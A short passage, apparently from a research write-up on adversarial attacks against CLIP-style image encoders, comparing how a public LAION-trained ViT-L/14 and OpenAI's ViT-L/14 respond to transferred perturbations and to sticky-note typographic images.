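A public encoder can therefore stand in for OpenAI's when studying some weaknesses but not others. All three of X-Transfer's pools include the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, and the perturbations made with those pools also mislead OpenAI's encoders. But on the sticky-note pictures, the same ViT-L/14 is wrong 33% of the time, compared with 60% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.
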